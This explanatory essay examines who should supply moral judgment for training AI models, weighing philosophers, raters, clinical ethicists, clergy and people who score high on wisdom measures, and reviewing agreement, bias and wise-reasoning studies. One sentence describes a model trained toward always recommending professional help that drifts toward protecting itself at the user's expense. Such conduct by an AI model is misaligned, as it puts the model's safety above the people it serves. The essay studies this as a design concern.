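# Wise reasoners, clinical ethicists, judges, clergy and moral exemplars as sources of moral judgment for AI

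## What would make someone a good source of moral judgment for an AI system?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude moral questions, including whether to report a colleague, how to share the care of a parent, and when to keep a secret. These assistants run on large language models, which developers train on very large bodies of text to produce replies in ordinary language. The training text alone does not determine how an assistant ought to reply, so developers add moral supervision, which is human input on which answers or actions are morally better. They therefore have to choose the people who supply it.

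Choosing a good source of moral judgment is harder than choosing a good chemist, whom a developer can test on problems with known solutions. Moral questions are normative, meaning they concern what ought to be done, and they have no answer key that all sides accept. Most of the evidence about who judges well is therefore indirect.

### Where human judgment enters

Human judgment enters an AI system through written principles, preference ratings, scoring guides, evaluation cases and advice to developers. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she should tell her dying father that his furniture business went bankrupt in the spring. He has perhaps two weeks to live. He built the business over forty years, believes it is doing well, and keeps asking about it.

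People who write principles for a model work furthest from her conversation. Some developers train their models towards a constitution, a written statement of the values and behaviour they want. Anthropic wrote one for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, and treats it as the final authority over its other guidance and training. Someone writing principles with the father in mind might propose "never help a user to deceive a vulnerable person", or a looser principle about truthfulness and what the other person wants to know. The wording matters beyond this one case. Anthropic mostly prefers judgment to strict rules, partly because it believes that narrow training has broad effects. It expects that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations may generalise towards protecting itself at the expense of the person it is talking to.

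Raters, the people who score or compare an AI system's outputs, usually read two finished replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model that predicts which reply people will prefer, then adjust the assistant so that its replies score well on that prediction. Here the first reply might urge the daughter to tell her father at once, because he has a right to know. The second might ask what he seems to want when he raises the subject, and suggest honest answers that do not force the whole story on him. If the rater picks the second, she may have done so for its kindness, for its respect for the father, or because it was better written. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) points out that current methods record that one answer is better but not why. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters with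 judges, who also have to apply abstract principles that conflict, and its analysis of two preference datasets found that raters had excessive discretion.

A scoring guide makes the reasons explicit. Its author lists what a good reply must contain and gives each item a weight: plus three for noticing that the father has asked directly, plus two for asking whether he still has decisions to make that depend on the truth, such as what to put in his will, and minus two for telling the daughter what to do without showing any interest in his wishes. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, uses guides like this. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases, a second expert reviewed each guide, and an AI model then checked replies against them. The guides reward reasoning more than verdicts. When experts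 wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases, the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Someone also has to write the cases that developers use to test a model. For the father's case, they would add variants: he has never asked; the daughter stands to inherit if he doesn't change his will; he once said that he would want to know. A good set shows whether the model's answer changes when a morally relevant fact changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. Finally, outsiders can advise the developer directly. A hospice chaplain might explain what dying people tend to ask about and why, and the developer might then rewrite a principle or add a test. Anthropic has held such conversations with clergy, philosophers and others, and hopes they will inform its constitution, its training and its choice of behaviours to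 evaluate (Anthropic, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, 2026).

### Who might do this work

Moral philosophers and paid crowds are the obvious candidates, but both have critics. In *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they differed on what it consists of. In experiments, however, superficial changes of wording sway philosophers' verdicts about as much as other academics'. Paid crowds are large, but nobody selects their members for moral judgment, and their backgrounds influence their ratings. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), when 30 crowd workers were asked to explain how they had arrived at each judgment, they deliberated more slowly, took up other people's perspectives more and recognised more limits to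 what they knew, which suggests that ordinary rating work encourages less of this reflection.

Other people also have some claim to judge well. Psychologists have built tests of wise reasoning, which means thinking about a concrete problem with intellectual humility, attention to context and change, consideration of other people's perspectives and a search for compromise. They have also built tests of the habit of checking one's first intuition. A developer could recruit people who score highly on these tests. Ethics consultants advise hospitals, patients and families on disputed decisions about care. Judges settle conflicts for a living and give reasons for their decisions. Clergy draw on long traditions of moral counsel. Moral exemplars are people whom others nominate or honour for outstanding conduct. Physicians, lawyers and other professionals face certain moral questions every week.

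Five tests let us compare such different groups. Do the members of each group agree with one another? Do irrelevant factors sway them? Has their work given them feedback that could have taught them good judgment? Does any skill they have carry over to questions outside that work? Do the people affected accept their judgment?

### Agreement within the group

Raw agreement overstates a group's consensus, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each read 100 cases like the father's and decide whether the child should tell the parent or hold back.

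| | Second rater: tell | Second rater: hold back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: tell | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First rater: hold back | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 cases, so observed agreement is 0.70. To find the agreement that chance would produce, multiply the rates at which each gives each answer: both would choose "tell" in 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 of cases and "hold back" in 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, which makes 0.50. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters in fact fill:

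κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement on moral verdicts can be low. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged the same 100 everyday dilemmas, and two of them preferred the same action in 65% of cases, for a kappa of 0.30. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low figure, because all three together reached 0.92 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, when judging what would benefit the person described. They could agree on what was good for one person and still disagree about what was right overall. The two experts who graded replies for *MoReBench* reached 0.75, but they were deciding whether a reply met a criterion someone else had written, which is easier to agree on.

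Kappa can be low even when two raters usually agree, if they give most items the same answer. If each rater approves 90 of 100 replies, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so a pair who agree on 82 replies have a kappa of zero. Comparing kappas between groups that judged different material can therefore mislead. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) reports an adjusted measure, PABAK, alongside kappa for this reason. PABAK sets chance agreement at one half when there are two possible answers, so the same pair would score 0.64.

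Disagreement within a group counts heavily against it if each case has one right answer. In the 30 cases on which the two raters above differ, at least one of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. If some dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions, an assumption of *MoReBench*, some of the disagreement is not error. Agreement does not prove accuracy, since a group can share a mistake. It can also hide differences of principle. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) separates agreement on the verdict from agreement on the grounds, which annotators choose from ten principles such as harm, veracity and gratitude. One rater may want the daughter to withhold the truth because it would hurt her father, and another because the business is no longer his concern. They will disagree once he needs the facts to revise his will.

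### Freedom from irrelevant influences

The review *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* defines a reliable moral judgment as one that depends only on factors we endorse as morally relevant. The order in which two cases appear is not such a factor, nor is a change of wording that leaves the facts the same. Overall, the review finds real but not strong evidence that factors like these influence moral judgments.

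The best-known test of experts is *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), which compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people in danger and a gamble that might save everybody or nobody. When the options were described by how many people would "die", 79% of the philosophers took the gamble, compared with 32% when equivalent options were described by how many would "be saved". Among the other participants, the share fell from 83% to 43%. The effect was no smaller when participants had to pause and were told to consider other ways of describing the case, or among those who said they were experts on this very problem.

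Mandel has argued that people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the switch would be rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts who know the puzzle should then show a smaller effect, and that the wording should have the same effect in both scenarios, but they found neither.

Later work is slightly more favorable to philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann) reports a preregistered study of five framing effects. By a strict statistical standard, laypeople were susceptible to two of them and moral philosophers to one, but the overall difference between the groups was not significant and the philosophers' advantage is statistically fragile. Such findings show that training in moral argument does not by itself prevent framing effects. They concern brief, artificial scenarios, and an ethicist who misjudges those might still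 give the daughter good advice. But a rater's task is much like the experiments, because raters also judge short texts one after another in some order.

### Feedback and transfer

Long practice sometimes improves judgment and sometimes only increases confidence. The standard account of the difference is Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had documented the skill of firefighters and other professionals, but to their surprise they largely agreed. Trustworthy intuition requires a regular environment, where observable cues have a stable connection to what happens next, and prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet these conditions when they sense that an infant has an infection before the blood test turns positive. People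 who predict the price of individual stocks do not, because their environment offers almost no valid cues.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

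Moral questions meet the conditions poorly. Suppose the daughter takes the advice and tells her father, who weeps, thanks her, and dies nine days later. The adviser will probably never hear of it. Even if they do, they cannot observe how those nine days would have gone had she kept quiet. A full record of both versions would still leave open the main question of whether the truth was worth his grief. That question is normative, and no later event settles it the way a blood test settles a diagnosis. Gratitude is a poor substitute for such feedback, since advisers who tell people what they want to hear also receive plenty of it.

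The difficulty is a matter of degree, because some consequences are plain, such as a family that stops speaking or a patient who regrets a decision for years, and an adviser who sees the same people again can learn from them. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues roughly this about hospital consultants, saying that they can become experts but that their working conditions make expertise harder to acquire and to recognise. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and a person who reasons through a case on paper relies on it less. Kahneman and Klein also found that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, so a group's confidence in its own moral judgment gives a developer only weak evidence that the judgment is good.

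The same article explains the need for the test of transfer. Professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. Auditors, for example, may do well with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less well with signs of fraud. Both the professionals and the people watching them find it hard to tell where the skill ends. An AI assistant takes questions from every part of life. A palliative-care physician may know better than almost anyone how to talk to the dying father, but have no special insight into whether the bankrupt firm should have paid its suppliers before its staff. In about 41% of the *MoReBench* scenarios, the AI system itself has to act, e.g. as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children, which no existing profession has practised.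 *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* argues that we should ask under what conditions philosophers' expertise works instead of whether they are moral experts, and this advice seems as sound for judges or clergy.

### Expertise, authority and acceptance

A person can have moral expertise, meaning they judge better than others do, without having the authority to decide. A surgeon may know far more than her patient about an operation, but the patient is still entitled to refuse it. Similarly, a chaplain may see more clearly than a daughter what her father needs to hear, but the daughter is entitled to decide whether to say it.

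The gap between the two causes less trouble with technical experts. *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* observes that we trust experts' factual claims because we assume somebody can check them independently against evidence, and that we grow sceptical when the claims turn out false. There is no comparable check on moral claims, and people disagree even about who the experts are. The philosopher Cholbi argues that we cannot decide who counts as a moral expert without relying on a moral theory. Somebody who thinks that only happiness counts and somebody who thinks lying is wrong in itself will name different people as good judges of the father's case.

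By picking its moral advisers, a developer takes a side on behalf of users who had no part in the choice. A commentator in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes this criticism of Claude's constitution, arguing that its emphasis on privacy, autonomy and individual wellbeing is distinctively Western. The criticism does not depend on these values being mistaken, since people may object to having no say in the values of a system they use even when they find no particular fault with its answers.

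Acceptance by the people affected is the test that bears on authority, but it is imperfect, because people can defer to a bad adviser out of habit and reject a good one out of prejudice. Acceptance also matters more for some tasks than for others. A group that judges well but that few people accept could still write evaluation cases, which anyone can inspect and dispute, but letting it write the principles would need a further argument.

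## Can wisdom be measured well enough to find wise people?

A developer who wants wise advice on cases like the dying father's can ask people to name someone they consider wise, or test everyone who applies. Psychologists have tried both. In one kind of test, called a performance measure, trained coders score what people say about a problem. Another, the global self-report, is a questionnaire that asks people what they are like in general. The newest kind asks people how they reasoned during one real conflict. Scores on different tests correlate only weakly, so the choice of test affects who is identified as wise.

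### Three kinds of test

The best-known performance measure is the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm. Paul Baltes and his colleagues, who developed it, regarded wisdom as expert knowledge about how to conduct and understand a life. An interviewer presents a short problem about an unnamed person, such as someone who looks back on their life and realises that they never achieved what they once wanted to. The participant thinks aloud about what someone in that position could consider and do. Coders then compare the transcript with an ideal answer on five criteria and score it from 1 to 7 on each.

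| Criterion | A remark that would earn credit | Correlation between coders |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | People look back for different reasons at different ages | 0.68 |
| Procedural knowledge | The person might turn their attention to what they did achieve | 0.72 |
| Lifespan contextualism | A young person has more chances to adjust their goals than an old one | 0.47 |
| Value relativism | A goal that matters greatly to one person may mean nothing to another | 0.61 |
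| Recognition and management of uncertainty | It is hard to give good advice even to people one knows well | 0.53 |

The correlations come from an Austrian project in which ten trained students, two for each criterion, coded the answers of 94 people. On lifespan contextualism, the two students often ranked the same transcripts quite differently. Coding is also expensive. To save money, the project transcribed fewer than 100 of its interviews with 170 people.

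Questionnaires avoid most of this expense. Respondents to the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale (SAWS) say how far they agree with 40 statements about hard experiences, emotions, reminiscence, humour and openness, such as "I have overcome many painful events in my life" and "I like being around persons whose views are strongly different from mine". The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale (3D-WS) has 39 statements on the cognitive, reflective and compassionate sides of wisdom. Many are reverse-scored, so agreeing with "Ignorance is bliss" (quoted in *Looking Beyond Linear*, 2022) lowers the score. The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory (ASTI) treats wisdom as a growing independence from status, possessions and other outward supports of the self. High scorers agree with statements such as "My peace of mind is not easily upset".

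Different kinds of people would score well on these scales. A retired soldier who has suffered a good deal and can laugh about it would do well on the SAWS, while a contented hermit might score higher than him on the ASTI. The daughter would learn little from either score about what either man would advise her to do.

Brienza, Kung and colleagues, in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, proposed a compromise between coding and questionnaires, the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS). Respondents first recall a recent disagreement with a friend or workmate and answer questions about where they were, what happened, and what they thought and felt. These questions are meant to bring back the episode itself, so that people rely less on their general picture of themselves. Respondents then rate 21 statements, from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "very much", according to what they did at the time. The statements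 cover five aspects of reasoning:

- other people's perspectives ("Put myself in the other person's shoes");
- change ("Looked for different solutions as the situation evolved");
- intellectual humility ("Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect");
- compromise ("Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us");
- an outsider's view ("Wondered what I would think if I was somebody else watching the situation").

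### Do high scorers flatter themselves?

Brienza and colleagues tested the SWIS on ten samples totalling 4,463 people, most of them American crowd workers and Canadian students. In one sample, people also took the global scales and several tests of bias. The test of impression management contains statements that hardly anyone could truthfully endorse, such as "I never cover up my mistakes", and only strong agreement counts. A similar test of self-deception includes "I never regret my decisions". To measure the bias blind spot, people read a description of self-serving bias and rated how strongly it affects them and how strongly it affects the average American. Their score was the gap between the two ratings. They also read four stories about someone acting under outside pressure, and received a point for a one-sided explanation if they explained the behaviour by character alone or by circumstances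 alone.

| Correlation with | SAWS | 3D-WS | ASTI | SWIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression management | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Self-deception | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| One-sided explanations | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.11 |

People who describe themselves as wise in general thus also tend to describe themselves as improbably honest and less biased than others. This does not quite prove that the global scales reward self-flattery, because some people do admit nearly all their mistakes and some are less biased than average. But if high scorers were describing themselves accurately, they should have done better on the four stories. High scorers on the 3D-WS and the ASTI did not, and those on the SAWS did only slightly better. High scorers on the SWIS had about the same small advantage as those on the SAWS and showed almost no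 sign of self-flattery.

The difference seems to come from asking about a single event. When another 501 students rated general versions of the SWIS statements, such as "I keep an eye out for ways things might change over time", their scores correlated at 0.30 with impression management and at 0.17 with self-deception, much like scores on the older questionnaires.

### Self-reports and coders

Self-reports can be inaccurate even when people aren't boasting. To check accuracy, Brienza and colleagues had participants read a summary of the conflict over Crimea in March 2014, days after the referendum there, and write about how it might unfold, why, and what should be done. Participants then filled in a version of the SWIS about how they had reasoned while writing. Two trained coders, who did not know the researchers' hypotheses, scored the texts for most of the same qualities.

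The self-reports predicted the coders' scores only weakly, with an unstandardised regression coefficient of B = 0.19. The published test statistic, t = 2.67 with 200 degrees of freedom, allows us to work out the correlation:

r = t / √(t² + df) = 2.67 / √(7.13 + 200) ≈ 0.19

Squaring this figure shows that people's reports of their own reasoning account for about 3.5% of the variation in coders' scores. The statements on intellectual humility did not reliably predict those scores. Brienza and colleagues point out that self-ratings and observers' ratings agree to a similar degree for other established traits. That is a fair defence of the SWIS as a research instrument, but a high self-rating is still weak evidence of how a coder would score someone's reasoning.

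In the same sample, people's self-reports about Crimea correlated at 0.44 with their self-reports about a quarrel with a friend. Brienza and colleagues read this as a sign that people carry their reasoning habits from one domain to another. But the correlation between self-reports about these two different conflicts was higher than the correlation between self-reports and coders' ratings of the same conflict. Some of the consistency may therefore come from how people fill in questionnaires; for instance, some people say yes to most things.

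The SWIS offers little protection against yes-saying, the tendency to agree with every statement, because agreeing with any of its 21 statements raises the score. The scale's developers began with 46 statements, nine of them reversed, and dropped the reversed ones because people seemed to be reacting to the negative wording. Later work suggests that this left scores partly reflecting yes-saying. Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, used a short questionnaire with two reversed statements to separate humility from yes-saying. Among 357 English-speaking Americans who also took the SWIS, scores on its five parts correlated with yes-saying at between 0.23 and 0.32. Only the part on other people's viewpoints correlated clearly more strongly with humility (0.53) than with yes-saying.

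### The same person in another conflict

A developer who looks for wise people assumes that they will still be wise next week. Brienza and colleagues gave the SWIS to 290 people twice, at least two years apart, and the two scores correlated at 0.48. This is respectable for such a long interval, but people were free to describe a similar conflict the second time. In a later study, 300 people described two conflicts of different types in one sitting, say one with a friend and one with a relative. These scores correlated at only 0.29. (The discussion section prints 0.31. A correction on the article's last page concerns notes on the factor analysis in the online supplement and changes none of the results given here.)

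Averaging over several conflicts gives a steadier score. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of k conflicts will be if any two of them correlate at r:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.29, three conflicts give a reliability of R = 0.87 / 1.58 = 0.55, and six give R = 1.74 / 2.45 = 0.71. Brienza and colleagues suggest three conflicts of at least two types as a practical compromise, but by their formula, the reliability of three conflicts is well below the 0.70 they use as an example of acceptable reliability.

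The correlation is low partly because people reason more wisely in some situations than in others. Respondents reported wiser reasoning about conflicts with friends than about conflicts at work, and wiser reasoning about conflicts they considered serious. Men reported wiser reasoning when they had argued with a woman than with another man.

Rudnev and colleagues studied this variation. They asked people to recall three differences of opinion: one of their own choosing, one in which they had turned out to be wrong, and one in which they had turned out to be right. For each, people said whether they had done six things, such as listening carefully to the other person, and if so how much. Two samples were English-speaking and Spanish-speaking US residents. The abstract gives their combined size as 633, but 593 remained after the researchers removed answers that looked automated. The third sample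 was 2,567 adults in 136 villages in rural Honduras, interviewed in person. The questionnaire starts with a plain yes or no because many villagers found numerical scales difficult.

In the two American samples, 74% and 81% of the variance in humility lay within persons, meaning that the same people were humbler in some disagreements than in others. Lasting differences between people accounted for the rest, about a quarter or less. In Honduras the within-person share was only 56%, though the abstract presents the American figures as if they covered the whole project.

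Some of this variation comes from the study's design. People who recall a disagreement in which they were wrong have already admitted their error, so the prompts nearly guarantee one humbler episode and one less humble one. The high percentages would probably fall if people described three ordinary disagreements. Even so, people's scores for any two of the disagreements correlated at only 0.16 to 0.32 in all three samples, close to what Brienza and colleagues found with a different questionnaire.

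The Honduran interviews also show that the effects of circumstances can easily be mistaken for differences in character. Women there reported less humility than men. They were also more likely to recall a disagreement with someone of lower status, often one of their own children, while men more often recalled arguing with equals or superiors. Both sexes reported more humility towards superiors. Once Rudnev and colleagues took the other person's status into account, the difference between men and women was no longer statistically significant. A rater who compares two replies on a screen is not arguing with anyone, and it is an open question which of these situations, if any, her work resembles.

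### The humility paradox

Intellectual humility means recognising that your knowledge is limited and that you may be mistaken. It is hard to measure by asking people about themselves, a problem Rudnev and colleagues call the humility paradox. An arrogant person may sincerely believe he is open to correction because he doesn't notice when he brushes it aside, while a humble person remembers doing so and rates herself lower. If this effect is strong enough, some of the least humble people will score at the top of a humility scale. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (2022) makes the same point about wisdom in general, and adds that ordinary questionnaires ask about typical behaviour, whereas wisdom matters most in rare and difficult situations.

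The paradox is plausible, but the Honduran and American data don't establish it. Rudnev and colleagues did not test it directly; they argue for it from earlier research in which the least competent people were often the most confident. Their own measure, which uses questions about specific acts, correlated at 0.28 with a standard questionnaire in which people rate their humility in general. That correlation should have been negative if arrogant people usually claimed the most humility on general questionnaires and questions about specific acts measured it accurately. The standard questionnaire therefore seems to measure some real humility, along with a good deal else. The paradox may also affect both measures, since someone who often interrupts may remember having listened carefully.

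### People whom others call wise

Asking people to nominate others avoids the problem of self-praise. Psychologists in the Austrian province of Carinthia, whose coders were mentioned above, asked in newspapers and on the radio for the names of particularly wise people and refused self-nominations. They received 82 names, and 47 of these people agreed to take part. The psychologists compared them with 123 controls, most of whom came from a random sample of the province's residents. Both groups took the SAWS, the 3D-WS and the ASTI. The psychologists also transcribed and coded answers to the Berlin problem from the nominees and 47 controls of similar age and sex.

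The nominees differed from the neighbours who served as controls in ways that have no obvious connection with wisdom. About 38% of the nominees had a university degree, compared with 13% of the controls. They also had larger vocabularies, but did no better on a test of abstract reasoning. Educated people who speak well may really be wiser on average, or they may only sound wiser, and they could give the same impression to the coders who score a performance measure. The researchers therefore adjusted for education and vocabulary when they compared the groups. They concluded that none of the four measures was better than the others by absolute standards, and advised colleagues to choose one according to the aspect of wisdom that interests them. Nominators also look for different qualities in different places, because ideas of wisdom vary between cultures.

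Psychologists wrote the Berlin criteria, so the scoring might favour people who talk like psychologists. In *People Nominated as Wise* (1995), Baltes and colleagues tested this by comparing the nominees with clinical psychologists and ordinary adults. The nominees did about as well as the psychologists, which makes it less likely that the test only rewards professional training. The result does not show that either group gives good advice, because the coders judged both by the same idea of a good answer.

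### Do these tests measure practical wisdom?

The philosopher Jason Swartwood argues in *Can We Measure Practical Wisdom?* (2020) that the psychologists' tests do not measure what philosophers since Aristotle have meant by practical wisdom, roughly the ability to work out what one ought to do, all things considered. In his view, the tests may still measure some of the abilities that practical wisdom requires.

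Suppose, for example, that the dying father also has a son, who wants him to sign a new will before learning that the business is bankrupt. The son asks his sister to say nothing until the will is signed. She puts herself in her brother's shoes, considers whether she might be mistaken, thinks about how things could change, imagines what an outsider would think and looks for a solution that suits them both. They agree that she will keep quiet until then and tell their father everything the next morning. She could honestly give herself a high score on the SWIS, even though she has helped her brother deceive a dying man about his will. She didn't see that it was wrong to compromise here, and none of the scale's 21 statements measures whether someone can see that.

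The Berlin criteria have the same problem. In one answer that illustrates value relativism, the speaker says that neither side is ever "right" when a couple disagrees about work and family. That is often sensible, but sometimes one spouse is exploiting the other, and a wise friend would notice.

Wisdom researchers accept part of this objection. Brienza and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who holds that information processing isn't wise or unwise in itself, but only in how well the solution fits the situation. The researchers' best reply is probably that a test of verdicts would need an answer key, which moral questions lack, whereas people with very different moral views can value humility and attention to others. This is an advantage for a developer whose users disagree about morality. Similar habits of thought also appear in many psychologists' definitions of wisdom.

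The researchers also have evidence from outside the scale. Many theories of wisdom hold that it involves balancing competing interests. Brienza and colleagues found that people with higher SWIS scores gave more equal weight to changing the other person and adapting themselves. They also divided the blame for the conflict more evenly. Scores on the global scales were either unrelated to this balance or associated with less of it. Yet people rated their own goals and their own share of the blame, so the finding still rests on self-report, and several SWIS statements are already about compromise. Dividing the blame equally is also a mistake when one party has plainly wronged the other.

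Some moral verdicts are still clear enough to provide a partial test of wisdom measures. In Honduras, Rudnev and colleagues compared people's humility scores with their attitudes to the use of violence to keep women in traditional roles. Those with higher scores endorsed such violence less, but the correlation was −0.06, which accounts for less than half of one per cent of the differences in people's attitudes.

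## Do wise reasoners judge conflicts and contested questions differently?

People who score high on wise reasoning tend to feel somewhat warmer towards the other side in a dispute, and short exercises can make other people slightly warmer too. Psychologists have tested this on protests, immigration, same-sex marriage and private quarrels. But they have mostly measured warmth, even-handedness or cooperation, and have rarely checked whether anyone reached the right verdict.

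### Warmth towards the other side

*Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts* (Brienza, Kung and Chao, 2021) reports five correlational studies and two experiments, each on a dispute then in the news. In the correlational studies, people who identified with one side looked at material about the dispute, rated one or both groups, and filled in the SWIS about how they had just reasoned.

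In Hong Kong in 2014, 75 students rated Umbrella Movement protesters on warmth and trust. Of these, 42 identified as protesters and 33 did not. Among students with low SWIS scores, the non-protesters gave clearly lower ratings than the protesters did. Among high scorers, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, though the sample was small. The following year, 337 US residents rated the police after a Black man died in police custody in Baltimore. Among those who identified strongly with the Baltimore demonstrators, high SWIS scorers rated the police more favorably than low scorers did, but less favorably than high scorers who did not identify strongly with the demonstrators.

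The other three studies used a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm). The table gives how much warmer participants felt towards the other side for each additional point they scored on the five-point SWIS.

| Dispute (2015) | Who rated whom | Extra warmth per SWIS point (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland visitors to Hong Kong | 298 Hong Kong Chinese rated mainland Chinese | 7.9 (4.4 to 11.3) |
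| US ruling on same-sex marriage | 144 Christians or conservatives rated gay people | 7.6 (0.5 to 14.8) |
| US ruling on same-sex marriage | 99 LGBTQ people or liberals rated Christians | 6.4 (1.6 to 11.2) |
| Sexuality and religion at a Canadian university | 166 Christian heterosexuals rated gay people | 7.5 (1.6 to 13.5) |
| Sexuality and religion at a Canadian university | 142 lesbian, gay or bisexual students rated Christians | 9.3 (2.6 to 16.0) |

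One point on the SWIS is a large difference between two people. In the 2015 Hong Kong study, the standard deviation was 0.59 points, so someone one standard deviation above the average would be about 7.85 × 0.59 = 4.6 degrees warmer towards mainlanders than someone at the average. Brienza and colleagues pooled all the studies except the Baltimore one and found a correlation of 0.21 between wise reasoning and warmth towards the other side, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in warmth. High scorers probably still preferred their own side. The gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other side was 1.24 standard deviations among low scorers and 0.67 among high scorers, although the estimate for high scorers is too imprecise to exclude zero.

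A tendency to agree with every statement, which inflates SWIS scores, is unlikely to explain these results. People with that tendency should also rate their own group more warmly, but SWIS scores did not predict warmth towards people's own group in any of the three thermometer studies. A more serious problem is that causation may run the other way. In one SWIS item, people report whether they "thought about the things both parties might have in common", which is easier to do with people they already like.

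The Canadian students also answered a standard questionnaire on whether they usually take other people's perspectives. Christian heterosexuals who said they did were warmer towards gay people, but lesbian, gay and bisexual students who said so were warmer only towards their own group. In both groups, students who reasoned more wisely about the dispute itself were warmer towards the other side, so wise reasoning seems to involve more than a general habit of taking perspectives.

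### A short exercise

To test whether wise reasoning causes the warmth, Brienza and colleagues randomly assigned 776 white British and American citizens to a written exercise or no exercise. The exercise group read a news article about immigration and then answered four questions, referring to themselves by name: how their perspective might differ from other people's, how the situation might change, what was uncertain, and how people could find an arrangement that made all parties happy. Their SWIS scores averaged 3.52, compared with 3.18 in the control group, which is unsurprising because the questions closely resemble the scale.

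The exercise narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their fellow citizens and towards immigrants (p = 0.030). The published intervals imply that it made them about 2.5 points warmer towards immigrants and 1.5 points cooler towards their compatriots, but neither change was significant on its own. The exercise had no reliable direct effect on people's willingness to meet someone with opposite views, their support for hostile immigration policies, whether they signed up to hear about volunteering, or how much of a 50-cent or 50-pence bonus they gave away. The study did find an indirect path from the exercise to giving, in which the exercise narrowed the gap and people with narrower gaps gave more. But it randomised only the exercise, so the link between the gap and giving is a correlation.

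Any careful thought might have the same effect. A 2020 experiment used a stricter comparison with 791 white Americans, at a time when hostility towards Chinese people had risen with the pandemic. One control group did nothing extra. The other wrote down their stance on the situation and three reasons for it, which is roughly what people do when asked to justify a moral judgment.

| | Warmth towards Chinese and Asian people | Warmth towards Americans and white people | Gap |
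|---|---|---|---|
| Wise-reasoning exercise | 66.5 | 69.5 | 3.0 |
| Stance and three reasons | 63.2 | 68.6 | 5.4 |
| No exercise | 62.6 | 67.7 | 5.1 |

Giving reasons for a stance did not narrow the gap at all. The wise-reasoning exercise made people significantly warmer towards the other group, by 3.6 points compared with the two control groups combined, but the main test of whether it narrowed the gap was not significant (p = 0.165, or 0.083 on the one-sided test the researchers had preregistered). The exercise did weaken the influence of politics on the gap. Each step towards conservatism went with a gap about 6.2 points wider in the control groups and 4.3 points wider after the exercise.

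The researchers also searched the written answers for an explanation. People who did the wise-reasoning exercise used longer words and wrote "they" less often than those who gave reasons, and both differences were associated with a smaller gap. Thinking of the other group less as "them" could plausibly explain the effect, but the word categories came from an exploratory search, and participants in the two conditions were answering different questions.

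### Other people's problems and one's own

In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) tested whether most people, like King Solomon, reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. They asked 104 students, all in relationships, to imagine either that their partner had slept with one of their close friends or that the same thing had happened to their best friend. Students who imagined their friend's situation scored more than a standard deviation higher on wise reasoning.

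Another 120 students imagined the same scenarios, but some were told to think in the third person, which psychologists call self-distancing. A student named Chris, for example, would ask why Chris feels this way. Students who distanced themselves from their own betrayal scored about as high as those who considered a friend's. The pattern was similar but weaker in a third experiment, with 469 American adults and a story of betrayal by a friend or relative. Distancing explained 1.5% of the variation in people's reasoning about their own problem, compared with 6% among the students. According to the article's subtitle, distancing "eliminates" the difference between reasoning about oneself and about others. The pooled estimate of the remaining difference was 0.15 standard deviations, but the interval around it, from −0.98 to 1.28, is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

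The questions are open to objection. One asked how important it was to search for a compromise, and another whether a person should put the well-being of the relationship above their own interests. Someone whose partner has just confessed to an affair may be right to reject both. A friend who recommends compromise may be wiser, or may have less at stake. Participants could also earn points by wanting more information about the circumstances, and people usually know less about a friend's relationship than about their own.

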